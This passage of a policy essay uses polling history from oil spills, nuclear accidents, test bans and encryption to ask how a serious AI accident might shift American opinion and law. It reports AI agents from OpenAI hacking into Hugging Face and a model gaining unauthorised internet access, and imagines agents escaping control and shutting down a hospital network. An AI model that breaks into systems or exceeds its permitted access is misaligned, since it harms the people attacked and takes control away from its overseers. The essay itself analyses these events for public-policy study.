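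If a crash came soon after a strict federal law passed, people would find it much easier to believe that over-regulation had caused it. Opponents can now point to only a few state laws. But if people had heard for months that a testing law would eliminate jobs, and jobs then disappeared, many would conclude that the warnings had been right, whatever the real cause.

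## What a serious AI accident would do

A recession could draw public attention away from AI, but a serious accident would draw attention to it. If people blamed an American company, AI would probably become a much more important issue to voters, support for safety rules would rise a little from its already high level, and much of both increases would fade within a year. If people blamed a Chinese attack, support for rules that slow American companies could fall.

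### From an event to a law

Suppose an American company's AI agent, a system that acts on its own to complete a task, breaks into a hospital network in Ohio and shuts it down for three days. News coverage leads more voters to care about AI, and journalists, lawyers and politicians argue over who was at fault. If most people blame the company, patients' families and advocacy groups can demand a rule that would have prevented the shutdown. Congress may pass one if a bill is ready and enough voters still care.

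An accident would lead to a law in five steps: news coverage, public concern, blame, organised demand and the law itself. The process could stop at any of them. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, an accident would lead to a law about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

School shootings often lead to blame but not to new laws. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that when an issue is bitterly disputed, more attention leads each side to fill the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution. AI rules are less disputed than gun laws, but AI companies and people who argue that America is in a race with China already offer a rival account.

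### Which events get attention, and for how long

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem to the top of the agenda. Thomas Birkland, one of DeLeo's co-authors, made the idea precise enough to test in 1997. On his definition, an event can become a focusing event if it meets these conditions:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
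- It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or a group of people with a shared interest.
- The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody knows beforehand how much attention one will get. The conditions exclude some disasters. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 pandemic wasn't a focusing event in this sense, because it developed over months, affected the whole world and didn't surprise experts. It still dominated Congress and the news. A gradual rise in AI-assisted hacking wouldn't meet the conditions either, but the hospital shutdown would.

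Anthony Downs, an economist, described what happens to public attention afterwards in a 1972 article about environmental problems. His cycle has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem:** the problem exists and worries experts, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. **Alarmed discovery:** an event shocks the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Counting the cost:** people learn how much money or convenience a solution would take.
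4. **Decline:** they get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. **Post-problem:** attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but any laws and agencies from the second stage remain.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if the problem hurt a minority while its source benefited many people. AI fits that description fairly well. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, and few of them would have been patients at the hospital in Ohio.

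Downs predicts that public interest will fall once the costs become clear, whatever the government does. Birkland also expects attention to fall, but he thinks a law passed in time can cause lasting change. Neither theory predicts how many months the attention will last. Birkland's main example is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident.

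Seventeen months is a long time to hold the public's attention, but other tankers spilled oil off California and Texas in the first half of 1990. That fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which found that change tends to follow experience with several events rather than a single one. The hospital shutdown would therefore matter more if it followed a series of smaller failures, or if a second hospital shut down while Congress was debating a bill.

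### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is a useful case because pollsters had asked about offshore drilling shortly before it, which makes it possible to measure the spill's effect on opinion. The Deepwater Horizon rig, which BP was leasing, exploded on 20 April and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for about three months.

Pew Research Center's *Offshore Drilling Support One Year after Gulf Oil Spill* (2011) gives the first three figures below. The last comes from Newstalk KGVO's *Do You Support Offshore Drilling?*, which reports Pew's poll from the following year.

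| Date | Favoured more offshore drilling | Difference from before the spill |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 63% | |
| June 2010 | 44% | −19 |
| March 2011 | 57% | −6 |
| 2012 | 65% | +2 |

YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011) shows almost the same pattern, with 62%, 44% and 57% in favour of drilling. The worst oil spill in American history reduced support for drilling by 19 points, and support recovered about two-thirds of that loss in nine months. If the effect shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every five and a half months.

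Two polls can't show that the rate was steady, and other polls suggest a faster recovery. In a monthly series combining several pollsters' questions, opposition to drilling jumped in April and May 2010 and was close to its old level by August, though it stayed slightly higher. The share of people who called the environment very important to them also jumped and fell back over those months.

Forgetting wasn't the only reason for the recovery. Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011) points out that turmoil in the Middle East had raised oil prices and made people worry about foreign supply. This gave people a new reason to want American oil, much as a Chinese breakthrough after an AI accident would give them a new reason to want faster American AI. A year after the spill, 64% also told YouGov they saw it as an unusual accident, not something they expected to see often.

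The Deepwater Horizon oil spill changed Democrats' views on offshore drilling much more than Republicans'. Gallup found that by late May 2010, Democrats' support for more coastal drilling was well below half, while Republicans' support had fallen only slightly. An AI accident could widen the party gap in the same way, even if it moved opinion in both parties in the same direction.

People who depended on the industry reacted differently too. The Associated Press and Yahoo interviewed a panel of Americans about drilling in 2008 and again in autumn 2010. In 2008, people in areas with many offshore oil jobs viewed drilling much as similar people elsewhere did. After the spill, they were clearly more favourable to it than others, probably because they now had jobs to defend. After an AI accident, people who work in the industry or use AI heavily in their jobs are the most likely to react this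 way, and there may be many more of them.

Congress did less after the Deepwater Horizon spill than it had after the Exxon Valdez. The House passed a drilling-safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The Obama administration halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf but lifted the ban in October. Support for drilling was recovering by the time a new Congress met in January.

The oil spill changed opinion about an industry, so the closest AI equivalent is a change in support for AI development rather than for safety rules. Support for rules has little room to grow, because 86% already favoured independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll. An accident could do much more to raise support for limits despite competition with China. In Gingrich's 2024 survey, 50% still wanted limits on AI after hearing about China. If an accident added 19 points to that and the effect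 faded as it did after the oil spill, support would be 69% soon after the accident and 56% nine months later. Lawmakers who wanted to pass a strict rule would have to act within a few months.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026 were serious enough to make national news. The largest became public in July, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common. The hack prompted new calls for regulation the same day, according to *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

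| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Signs of unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI agents, according to researchers |
| July | News breaks that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face |
| September | The head of Anthropic calls for a slowdown, and Trump rejects it |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 and 30 September | A lawsuit against OpenAI and a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" |
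| From September | AI-assisted hacking rises sharply |

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The pause continued while the company checked new network controls, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026).

The rise in hacking was less dramatic but affected more people. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked increase in AI-assisted hacking from September. Attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were of familiar kinds, but faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled hackers had been targeting critical infrastructure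 since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March and repeated some of the questions in its September poll.

| Question | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
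| Oppose an AI data centre in my community | not in the table | 65% | 72% |

The September data-centre figure comes from Claims Journal. The margin of error on a change between the two 2026 polls is about 5 points, so the 7-point rise in opposition to data centres is probably real, but the 2-point fall in the share answering "more harm" could be chance. The big change in opinion about harm came before March, when no AI had yet hacked Hugging Face.

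One explanation is that Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and a break-in at a company most people have never heard of didn't affect those. Data centres can raise electricity bills, so it makes sense that opinion moved on those instead. The hack was sudden and the public heard about it quickly, as Birkland's conditions require, but the harm fell on a small community of software developers.

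The story may also not have been the kind that frightens most people. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A criminal who used AI to empty people's bank accounts would probably have moved opinion more than OpenAI's agents did.

Timing could have hidden a small effect. If the hack had raised the "more harm" share by 4 points in July, and the effect had faded as slowly as the oil spill's, about 3 points would have remained by late September, too few for polls of this size to detect. OpenAI's pause came too late to influence the results much, since International Business Times reported it on 28 September, the day after the interviews ended.

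Democrats and Republicans could also have shifted in opposite directions, cancelling each other out. Trump attacked AI guardrails ten days before Quinnipiac began interviewing, which may have reassured some Republicans while the incidents alarmed Democrats. In an Economist poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

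YouGov did find rising concern, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found the same in Britain after the September warnings. Answers to questions about the risks of AI seem to have changed more than answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. Navigator Research also found a six-point rise in demand for regulation, which fits this pattern, but the rise took place over ten months, and the incidents were only part of what happened in that time.

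On the evidence so far, these incidents made people somewhat more worried about AI without changing their basic view of it. They are weak evidence of how people would react to a serious accident, because none of them shut down a city's power or killed hospital patients. Jain reports that Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument, discussing why so few voters ranked AI as a top issue, said he worried that it would take a crisis to change that. The autumn's hacking could still cause such a crisis.

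### How blame decides the direction

People can treat the same accident as bad luck, negligence or an attack, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that officials and companies can escape responsibility by claiming that nobody could have foreseen a sudden event. That claim also weakens the demand for a rule, because a rule seems pointless against chance.

OpenAI would find it hard to use that defence for the Hugging Face attack, because it has acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour should have triggered a faster response (International Business Times, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July*, 2026). In July, however, its president described the attack as a sign of the times (Forlini, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face...*, 2026). If every AI company faces the same danger, OpenAI looks less careless,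 but the case for industry-wide rules gets stronger.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that sued OpenAI, wants a court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless but accepts that the breach was serious. At the Senate hearing the next day, the Republican senator Josh Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026) reports these details in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

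Yet the senators also disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, even though the hearing was about an American company's agents attacking a company based in New York. In the Quinnipiac poll that week, 81% said safety should come before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Either opinion could shape how the public responds to an accident.

The table shows how four invented accidents might change the mind of the voter from the earlier framing example, who favours a testing rule as long as her total is above zero. The numbers are guesses, but the direction of each change follows from the theory.

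| Accident | Safety: weight × score | Lead: weight × score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 4 | 0.3 × −3 | 1.9 |
| An American lab loses control of an agent | 0.8 × 7 | 0.2 × −3 | 5.0 |
| Criminals misuse an AI model | 0.7 × 5 | 0.3 × −3 | 2.6 |
| A Chinese lab loses control of an agent | 0.5 × 4 | 0.5 × −3 | 0.5 |
| China attacks using AI | 0.3 × 4 | 0.7 × −6 | −3.0 |

**An American lab's error** would help supporters of rules the most. The hospital shutdown would make the danger concrete, and a test before release is an obvious way to prevent another. Voters would therefore give safety more weight and expect the rule to do more good. Most Americans already distrust the heads of AI companies, so they would be quick to blame those executives. Trump's voluntary deal with the industry would look like a failure, which could help Democrats but also make Republicans defend it.

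**Criminal misuse** would divide the blame. If a gang used an AI model to lock a water company's computers and demand a ransom, some people would want the police to catch the gang, and others would ask why the model helped. The AI Policy Institute found that few Americans want to put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, so support for rules should still rise. But people might demand identity checks for customers rather than tests for loss of control. If the gang used a Chinese open model, which anyone can download, American testing rules wouldn't have stopped it, and people might ask for a ban on Chinese models instead.

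**A Chinese lab's error** could help either side. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes and shuts down the same hospital in Ohio. Supporters of rules could argue that any lab can lose control of its systems, so both countries need the same tests, while supporters of the race could argue that a careless rival must not lead. An American rule wouldn't have prevented the accident, so the voter doesn't raise her safety score. She thinks more about China but still narrowly supports rules. Demand for export controls would probably grow more than demand for rules at home. An agreement with China would seem more necessary but also harder to trust.

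A Chinese attack is the worst case for rules that slow companies down. If China's government used AI to cut off electricity in Texas, voters would worry mostly about defence and think falling behind was much worse than before. Earlier evidence is consistent with this. Americans wanted more defence spending when they disliked the Soviet Union more, and Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky were more willing to use it in war.

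Even then, some rules could gain support. Letting the government delay models that could attack power grids, or making companies protect their models from theft, would look like part of the country's defence. Republican support for such delays, which was 81% in the ARI poll, might grow. A general slowdown, or independent audits that took months, would be much harder to justify.

Investigators can take weeks to trace a cyberattack, and AI agents could make that harder. If an attack cut power in Texas, the public would hear guesses about who was responsible before there was evidence. Trump could blame China within hours, while Democrats blamed the company whose model the attackers had used. Many voters would believe their own party's account, and some would keep believing it after investigators reported their findings.

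## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear power is a better guide than Deepwater Horizon to how long a disaster affects opinion, because it has had three famous accidents and American pollsters were asking about it before the first. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to the race argument. During the Cold War, pollsters often asked Americans whether they supported limits on U.S. nuclear weapons while the country was competing with the Soviet Union, and the answers depended heavily on whether the limits also applied to the Soviets.

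### The decline before any accident

Americans started out hopeful about nuclear power, with some reservations. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of old polls, reports a 1957 poll in which 20% were almost sure that nuclear power would bring great benefits to mankind, 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely, and 14% were doubtful. By 1964, 45% expected it to be a benefit to mankind and 28% expected it to be a curse.

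Support for nuclear power was already slipping before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that Harris polls had once found three supporters for every opponent, but only two by October 1978. That month, 56% opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% were in favour, a sharp reversal of Harris's earlier results. The sociologist Eugene Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* reports that the last order for an American reactor also came in 1978. Anyone comparing opinion in 1975 with opinion in 1985 would therefore blame the accident for a change that had already begun. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, since the biggest recent jump in worry about it came before the incidents of summer 2026.

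### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The polling firm Harris repeatedly asked Americans whether to build more nuclear plants, so the accident's effect on public opinion is unusually easy to follow.

| When | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
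| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Supporters' lead fell by 25 points, the equivalent of about one person in eight changing sides. By August it had regained 18 of those points, recovering faster than support for offshore drilling did after the Gulf oil spill. But a presidential commission reported on the accident in late October, and opponents briefly pulled ahead. A serious AI accident would probably lead to an inquiry too, and its report could give lawmakers a second chance to act after the initial attention had faded.

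The accident did not turn most people against the industry. According to HuffPost, only 23% wanted to close all nuclear plants, and 60% disagreed. Nobody had visibly come to harm, and although people were afraid of nuclear power, they thought they needed it. In 1979 Americans named energy shortages as the country's most important problem after inflation and the cost of living.

They also wanted nuclear power to be safer. Resources compared twelve questions that linked new plants with a statement about safety, and found that opposition could differ by 40 points depending on the level of safety described in the question. Between 67% and 75% approved of pausing new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% would have disapproved of new licences if the government required better standards. As with AI, many people who supported a pause seem to have wanted regulation more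 than a smaller industry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the plants, was able to tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. No American agency has a comparable duty to license frontier models. Tightening the rules after an AI accident would therefore require a new law, and public attention would have to last much longer for one to pass.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had a more lasting effect. For the first time a majority of Americans, 62%, opposed building more plants. A Gallup poll for Newsweek a few days after the accident found 34% in favour of generating electricity from nuclear power and 49% against (Bolsen and Cook, 2007, *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*). Rosa argues that Chernobyl turned the ambivalence people felt after Three Mile Island into firm opposition. In March 1999, 60% still opposed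 building more plants and 26% were in favour.

Opposing new plants did not always mean opposing nuclear power, though. In another poll in March 1999, 45% supported using nuclear power to generate electricity and 31% opposed it. In November 1986, only months after Chernobyl, 52% called nuclear power a realistic choice but not a good one.

Chernobyl is also the closest precedent for an accident in a rival's AI laboratory. Many Americans became more opposed to their own country's nuclear plants after it, even though they could have blamed Soviet carelessness and American power companies didn't use that type of reactor. An accident in a Chinese laboratory might therefore raise support for American AI rules by more than was assumed in the example of the Ohio hospital. The cases differ in an important way, though, because nobody in 1986 was arguing that America had to build power stations faster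 than the Soviet Union.

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. In Pew polls, support for increased use of nuclear power fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39% about a week after the disaster (Koch, *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*, 2011). Yale researchers found that support for new plants fell six points between 2010 and May 2011 (Live Science, *Fukushima Disaster Chilled Opinions on Nuclear Power*, 2012).

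Polls differ on how long Fukushima's effect on public opinion lasted. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reported that 57% favoured using nuclear energy, the same as a few days before the disaster. But in University of Oklahoma surveys, support for new reactors fell below half and stayed there for nearly a decade, according to Innovation News Network. Gallup's question was about using nuclear energy and Oklahoma's was about building more reactors, the same difference as between the two questions from 1999. Accidents seem to reduce support for expanding an industry for longer than they reduce acceptance of what it already does. If AI followed that pattern, an accident would affect support for building more powerful models for longer than it affected people's use of existing chatbots.

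### Whether energy prices explain the recovery

Gallup has asked the same question about using nuclear energy since 1994. These are some of the results, mostly from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*:

| Year | In favour |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% |
| 2001 | 46% |
| 2010 | 62% |
| 2012 | 57% |
| 2015 | 51% |
| 2016 | 44% |
| 2019 | 49% |
| 2022 | 51% |
| 2025 | 61% |

American support for nuclear energy was lowest in 2016, five years after the last major accident. Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, suggests that cheap petrol had reduced worry about energy to a 15-year low, so people saw less need for nuclear plants. Republican support fell from 68% to 53% in one year.

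Other evidence fits this explanation. Oil rose from about $30 a barrel in early 2001 to over $70 in 2005, and support for nuclear energy in Gallup's polls rose from 46% in 2001 to 56% in 2006. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* finds that opposition grows as people worry less about the cost and supply of energy. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specialises in polling about nuclear power, found more support among people who saw energy as a serious problem.

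Energy prices don't explain the latest rise in support for nuclear power very well. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy rose by ten points. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59% favoured more plants, up from 43% in 2020. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, and 13% mentioned economic benefits. People's stated reasons are not always their real ones, but these answers suggest that petrol prices were not the only cause.

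Support for nuclear power has risen by 15 or 16 points in both parties since 2020. Party leaders may be part of the reason. Trump and members of both parties in Congress want more nuclear power, so voters in each party hear support from their own side. Demand from AI is another possible cause, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon want nuclear plants to power their data centres.

Support for nuclear power is still growing. In March 2026, 46% of Americans told Gallup (2026) that the country should put more emphasis on it, up from 39% in 2021 and 32% in 2019. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, and both shares had grown since 2022. However, 53% in Gallup's poll opposed a nuclear plant in their area, fewer than the seven in ten who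 opposed a local AI data centre, according to Gallup's *Energy*.

Public opinion of nuclear power recovered partly because people found new reasons to want it, as happened with offshore drilling. After an AI accident, the race with China would be a more abstract reason to want AI than a petrol bill is to want drilling.

### Stopping nuclear tests

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died of radiation poisoning. The Indian prime minister called for an end to testing, and radioactive fallout became a public controversy. Nine years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

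In polls from 1946 to 1963, large majorities of Americans seemed to support both nuclear testing and a ban on it. The political scientist Eugene Rosi noticed in the 1960s that people distinguished between stopping American tests and agreeing with Moscow that both countries would stop, but he still considered their opinions volatile. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a doctoral thesis on arms control and public opinion, sorted the questions from 42 national and 18 state polls by what they asked and found that opinion was fairly stable within each group. Support for continuing tests averaged 60% over those years, and support for a ban that included the Soviet Union averaged 67%.

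The clearest evidence is a two-step question that pollsters asked in 1955 and 1956. They first asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests, and 80% said no. They then asked that 80% whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia and the United States, to sign an agreement to stop, and 62% of them said yes, or about 50% of the whole sample. Graham adds the 15% who had already said the United States should stop, which gives 65% in favour of a mutual ban and 27% against.

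This design rules out some of the usual problems with comparing polls. The same people answered both questions, a few seconds apart, and half of the public went from opposing a halt to supporting one when it also applied to the rival. Some may have agreed because the second question sounded reasonable, but polls with other wordings found a similar gap:

| Question | For stopping | Against |
|---|---|---|
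| 1955 and 1956: America stops testing hydrogen bombs | 15% | 80% |
| 1955 and 1956: all countries stop, including Russia (both steps combined) | 65% | 27% |
| April 1957: America stops if all other nations do, including Russia | 64% | 28% |
| April 1958: America stops (Russia not mentioned) | 28% | 60% |
| July 1963: agreement with the Russians | 73% | 17% |
| August 1963: Senate approves the treaty | 61% | 18% |

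The 1957, 1958 and August 1963 figures are from Gallup polls listed in *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, which the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers issued in the 1990s while campaigning for a ban. The wording may not explain all of the 36-point difference between the 1957 and 1958 results, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 may have hardened American opinion.

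These voters were familiar with the idea of a race with Russia. They wanted to win it if it continued, but would have been glad to see it stop. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported in July 1963 that 82% approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing in 1961 after the Soviets did. The most common reason, which 45% of the public gave in their own words, was to stay ahead of Russia. Yet 73% of the same public favoured a ban, though about a quarter of the public supported it only on conditions, mostly that Russia kept its word or that there were inspections.

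Americans didn't need to trust the Soviet Union to support an agreement. In a Minnesota poll in July 1957, 80% said that nobody could count on Russia to live up to a test ban. In November 1963, after the treaty had taken effect, 73% of Americans told Harris that signing it did not mean Russia had become more peaceful. Most voters in Gingrich's 2024 survey distrusted China in the same way. The test ban suggests that most people can support an agreement despite such distrust, though they may insist on checks.

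### Delay, moratoriums and party leaders

Two Gallup questions from February 1950 suggest that delay by itself reduces support for arms control talks. Before President Truman announced that America would develop the hydrogen bomb, 49% wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia to control the atom bomb before trying to make a hydrogen bomb. After the announcement, 69% wanted to try again for an agreement to control both. Graham treats this as a change of opinion in response to dramatic news, but some of the 20-point difference probably comes from the wording, because only the first question required America to wait while it negotiated. An AI proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards could lose support for the same reason.

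Opinion also followed what governments did. From 1958 to 1961, both countries observed an informal moratorium on testing. During that time, one poll found a majority opposed to American tests in the atmosphere, the only such result in Graham's collection. The majority had disappeared by early 1961. After the Soviets broke the moratorium and America resumed testing underground, 89% in a Minnesota poll approved. Opinion had begun to shift before the Soviet tests, so the Soviet breach was not the only cause, but support for restraint was weak without a treaty.

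Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, campaigned for an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and President Eisenhower opposed him. Public opinion on a test ban split sharply along party lines during the campaign and for about six months after the election. Eisenhower then changed his position, and the split faded. A party gap on AI rules could close in the same way if a Republican president supported them, although party loyalty was weaker in the 1950s.

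Graham thinks campaigners against nuclear testing misjudged the public. They urged America to stop testing because of fallout, but most people opposed stopping alone, and only about 10% to 20% gave fallout as a reason to end testing or support a ban. Graham argues that the campaigners hid the strong support for a mutual ban, and that Kennedy learned of it only after he had decided to settle for a limited treaty. Graham probably blames the campaigners too much, because the American and Soviet governments also couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests. But advocates of AI rules could make the same mistake if they let people confuse safety testing requirements with a one-sided halt.

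Graham also proposes a scale for how much public opinion matters. Support between 60% and 69% can influence policy against powerful opposition within the government, and support of 80% or more "sweeps all political opposition away". AI rules don't fit this scale well, since they have had about 80% support in many polls without producing a federal law. The test ban took years, and when pollsters asked people to name the most important problem, no more than 5% mentioned testing. Graham finds little sign that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 changed what the public wanted, but it frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, into negotiating. The two leaders decided to seek the treaty, and public support made it easier to ratify.

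The treaty also had a drawback for those who wanted stronger limits. Underground testing became routine, which helped both countries keep developing weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Public attention to nuclear weapons fell after 1963, as the historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. The thermostatic model would predict this decline after a visible but partial success.

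### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, a mass movement called for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan answered that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, much as opponents of AI rules now warn about China.

In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons. But most opposed it if it would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, or if either side could cheat undetected. That year, voters approved a freeze in nearly all the states that held a referendum on it. The House passed a weakened resolution in 1983, and the Senate rejected the freeze.

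Unlike most AI polls, the freeze polls asked people to assume that the limit would help the Soviet Union, and support collapsed. This is the best historical evidence that support for AI rules would also fall sharply if people became certain that the rules would put China ahead. It doesn't show that they would become certain. Reagan argued for years that a freeze would help the Soviet Union, and most people still supported one when the question didn't ask them to assume he was right.

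Most Americans supported a ban on nuclear tests despite the race argument, but their support did Reagan little harm in elections. In November 1984, the month he won 49 of the 50 states against a Democrat who supported the freeze, 69% of Americans in a Harris poll favoured an agreement with the Soviets to ban underground tests. In April 1986, 56% wanted America to join a Soviet halt to testing for as long as it lasted, and 35% didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban*. Reagan insisted that the tests were vital and continued them.

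### How far the comparison with AI goes

For three decades, most Americans supported nuclear limits that also bound the Soviet Union and opposed limits that bound only the United States. If opinion on AI rules followed opinion on test bans, perhaps 15% to 30% of Americans would support U.S. rules that China did not match. Yet at least half of the public chose limits or caution in the AI polls that mentioned China.

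The most likely reason is that a safety rule is much milder than a halt. A company that has to test a model can still release it, whereas a country that stops testing bombs has given something up. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to opinion on an AI pause than to opinion on safety rules. It suggests that support for a pause would be fairly weak if America paused alone and strong if China also agreed to one. A pollster could check this by copying the two-step question from 1955, first asking whether American companies should stop training more powerful models, then asking those who said no whether they would accept an agreement that also stopped Chinese companies.

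Support for rules also depends on who builds the technology. The American government made the bombs, and people saw them as their own protection. Private companies make frontier models, and most Americans distrust the people who run those companies. A rule that restrains OpenAI doesn't feel like disarmament to someone who thinks OpenAI is the danger. This difference would shrink if the Pentagon came to depend on frontier models, because a rule that delayed them would then delay the military.

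Polls show that people learned a great deal about fallout between 1955 and 1961 and worried about it more, but this hardly changed their view of nuclear testing. Their view depended much more on whether the Russians would stop testing. This is a reason to doubt that support for AI limits will be weaker because everyone knew about Hiroshima and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale.

Verification is the most serious difference. Each side could detect the other's nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, so the 1963 treaty needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the treaty left them out. Training an AI model produces no such signal. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and governments can count some of the chips that go into it, but neither method shows what the chips are computing. An agreement limiting the size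 of data centres would therefore be easier to verify than one limiting what companies may train, just as atmospheric tests were easier to detect than underground ones. In 1963, 11% of Americans would support a test ban only with inspection, and another 11% only if Russia kept its word. Those shares would probably be larger for an AI agreement, because cheating is easier.

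## Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments have wanted a way to read encrypted messages because encryption can stop police and intelligence agencies from reading those of criminals and foreign spies, even when a judge has approved the search.

Opponents of a nuclear freeze said that limits would help a rival, as opponents of AI rules say now. In the encryption disputes, by contrast, security agencies wanted limits, and companies replied that limits would drive their customers to foreign competitors. National security can therefore be an argument for or against a rule, depending on what the rule restricts.

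### The Clipper chip and the export limits

In April 1993, Bill Clinton's administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to the police only with legal authorisation. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many that the market would follow (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*).

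In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans (Time, 1994), two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than police wiretaps. When the pollsters told people about the chip, 80% opposed it. Few respondents can have known much about it beforehand, so the pollsters' description probably influenced their answers a lot.

The policy continued despite that 80%. The government had adopted the chip's technology as a federal standard a month before the poll. Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could get round the government's access. The administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys instead, and pursued this until about 1997.

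To find out why the government gave up, Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 former officials, campaigners, industry figures and others involved in the dispute. They concluded that the decisive factor was industry's warning that foreigners wouldn't buy products the American government could unlock. Kehl and colleagues, whose institute favours strong encryption, give more credit to Blaze and to a broad coalition of campaigners, but the policy lasted about three years after Blaze's paper. Interviewees may misremember or defend their own records, though the officials who lost had little reason to flatter the industry. One of them, Richard George of the National Security Agency (NSA), disagreed with the rest and credited public anger about privacy.

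The same commercial argument applied to exports. Until 1996 the government classified encryption as a munition and usually refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. Some companies made a weaker version for foreign customers, while others sold the weak version to everyone because making two cost too much.

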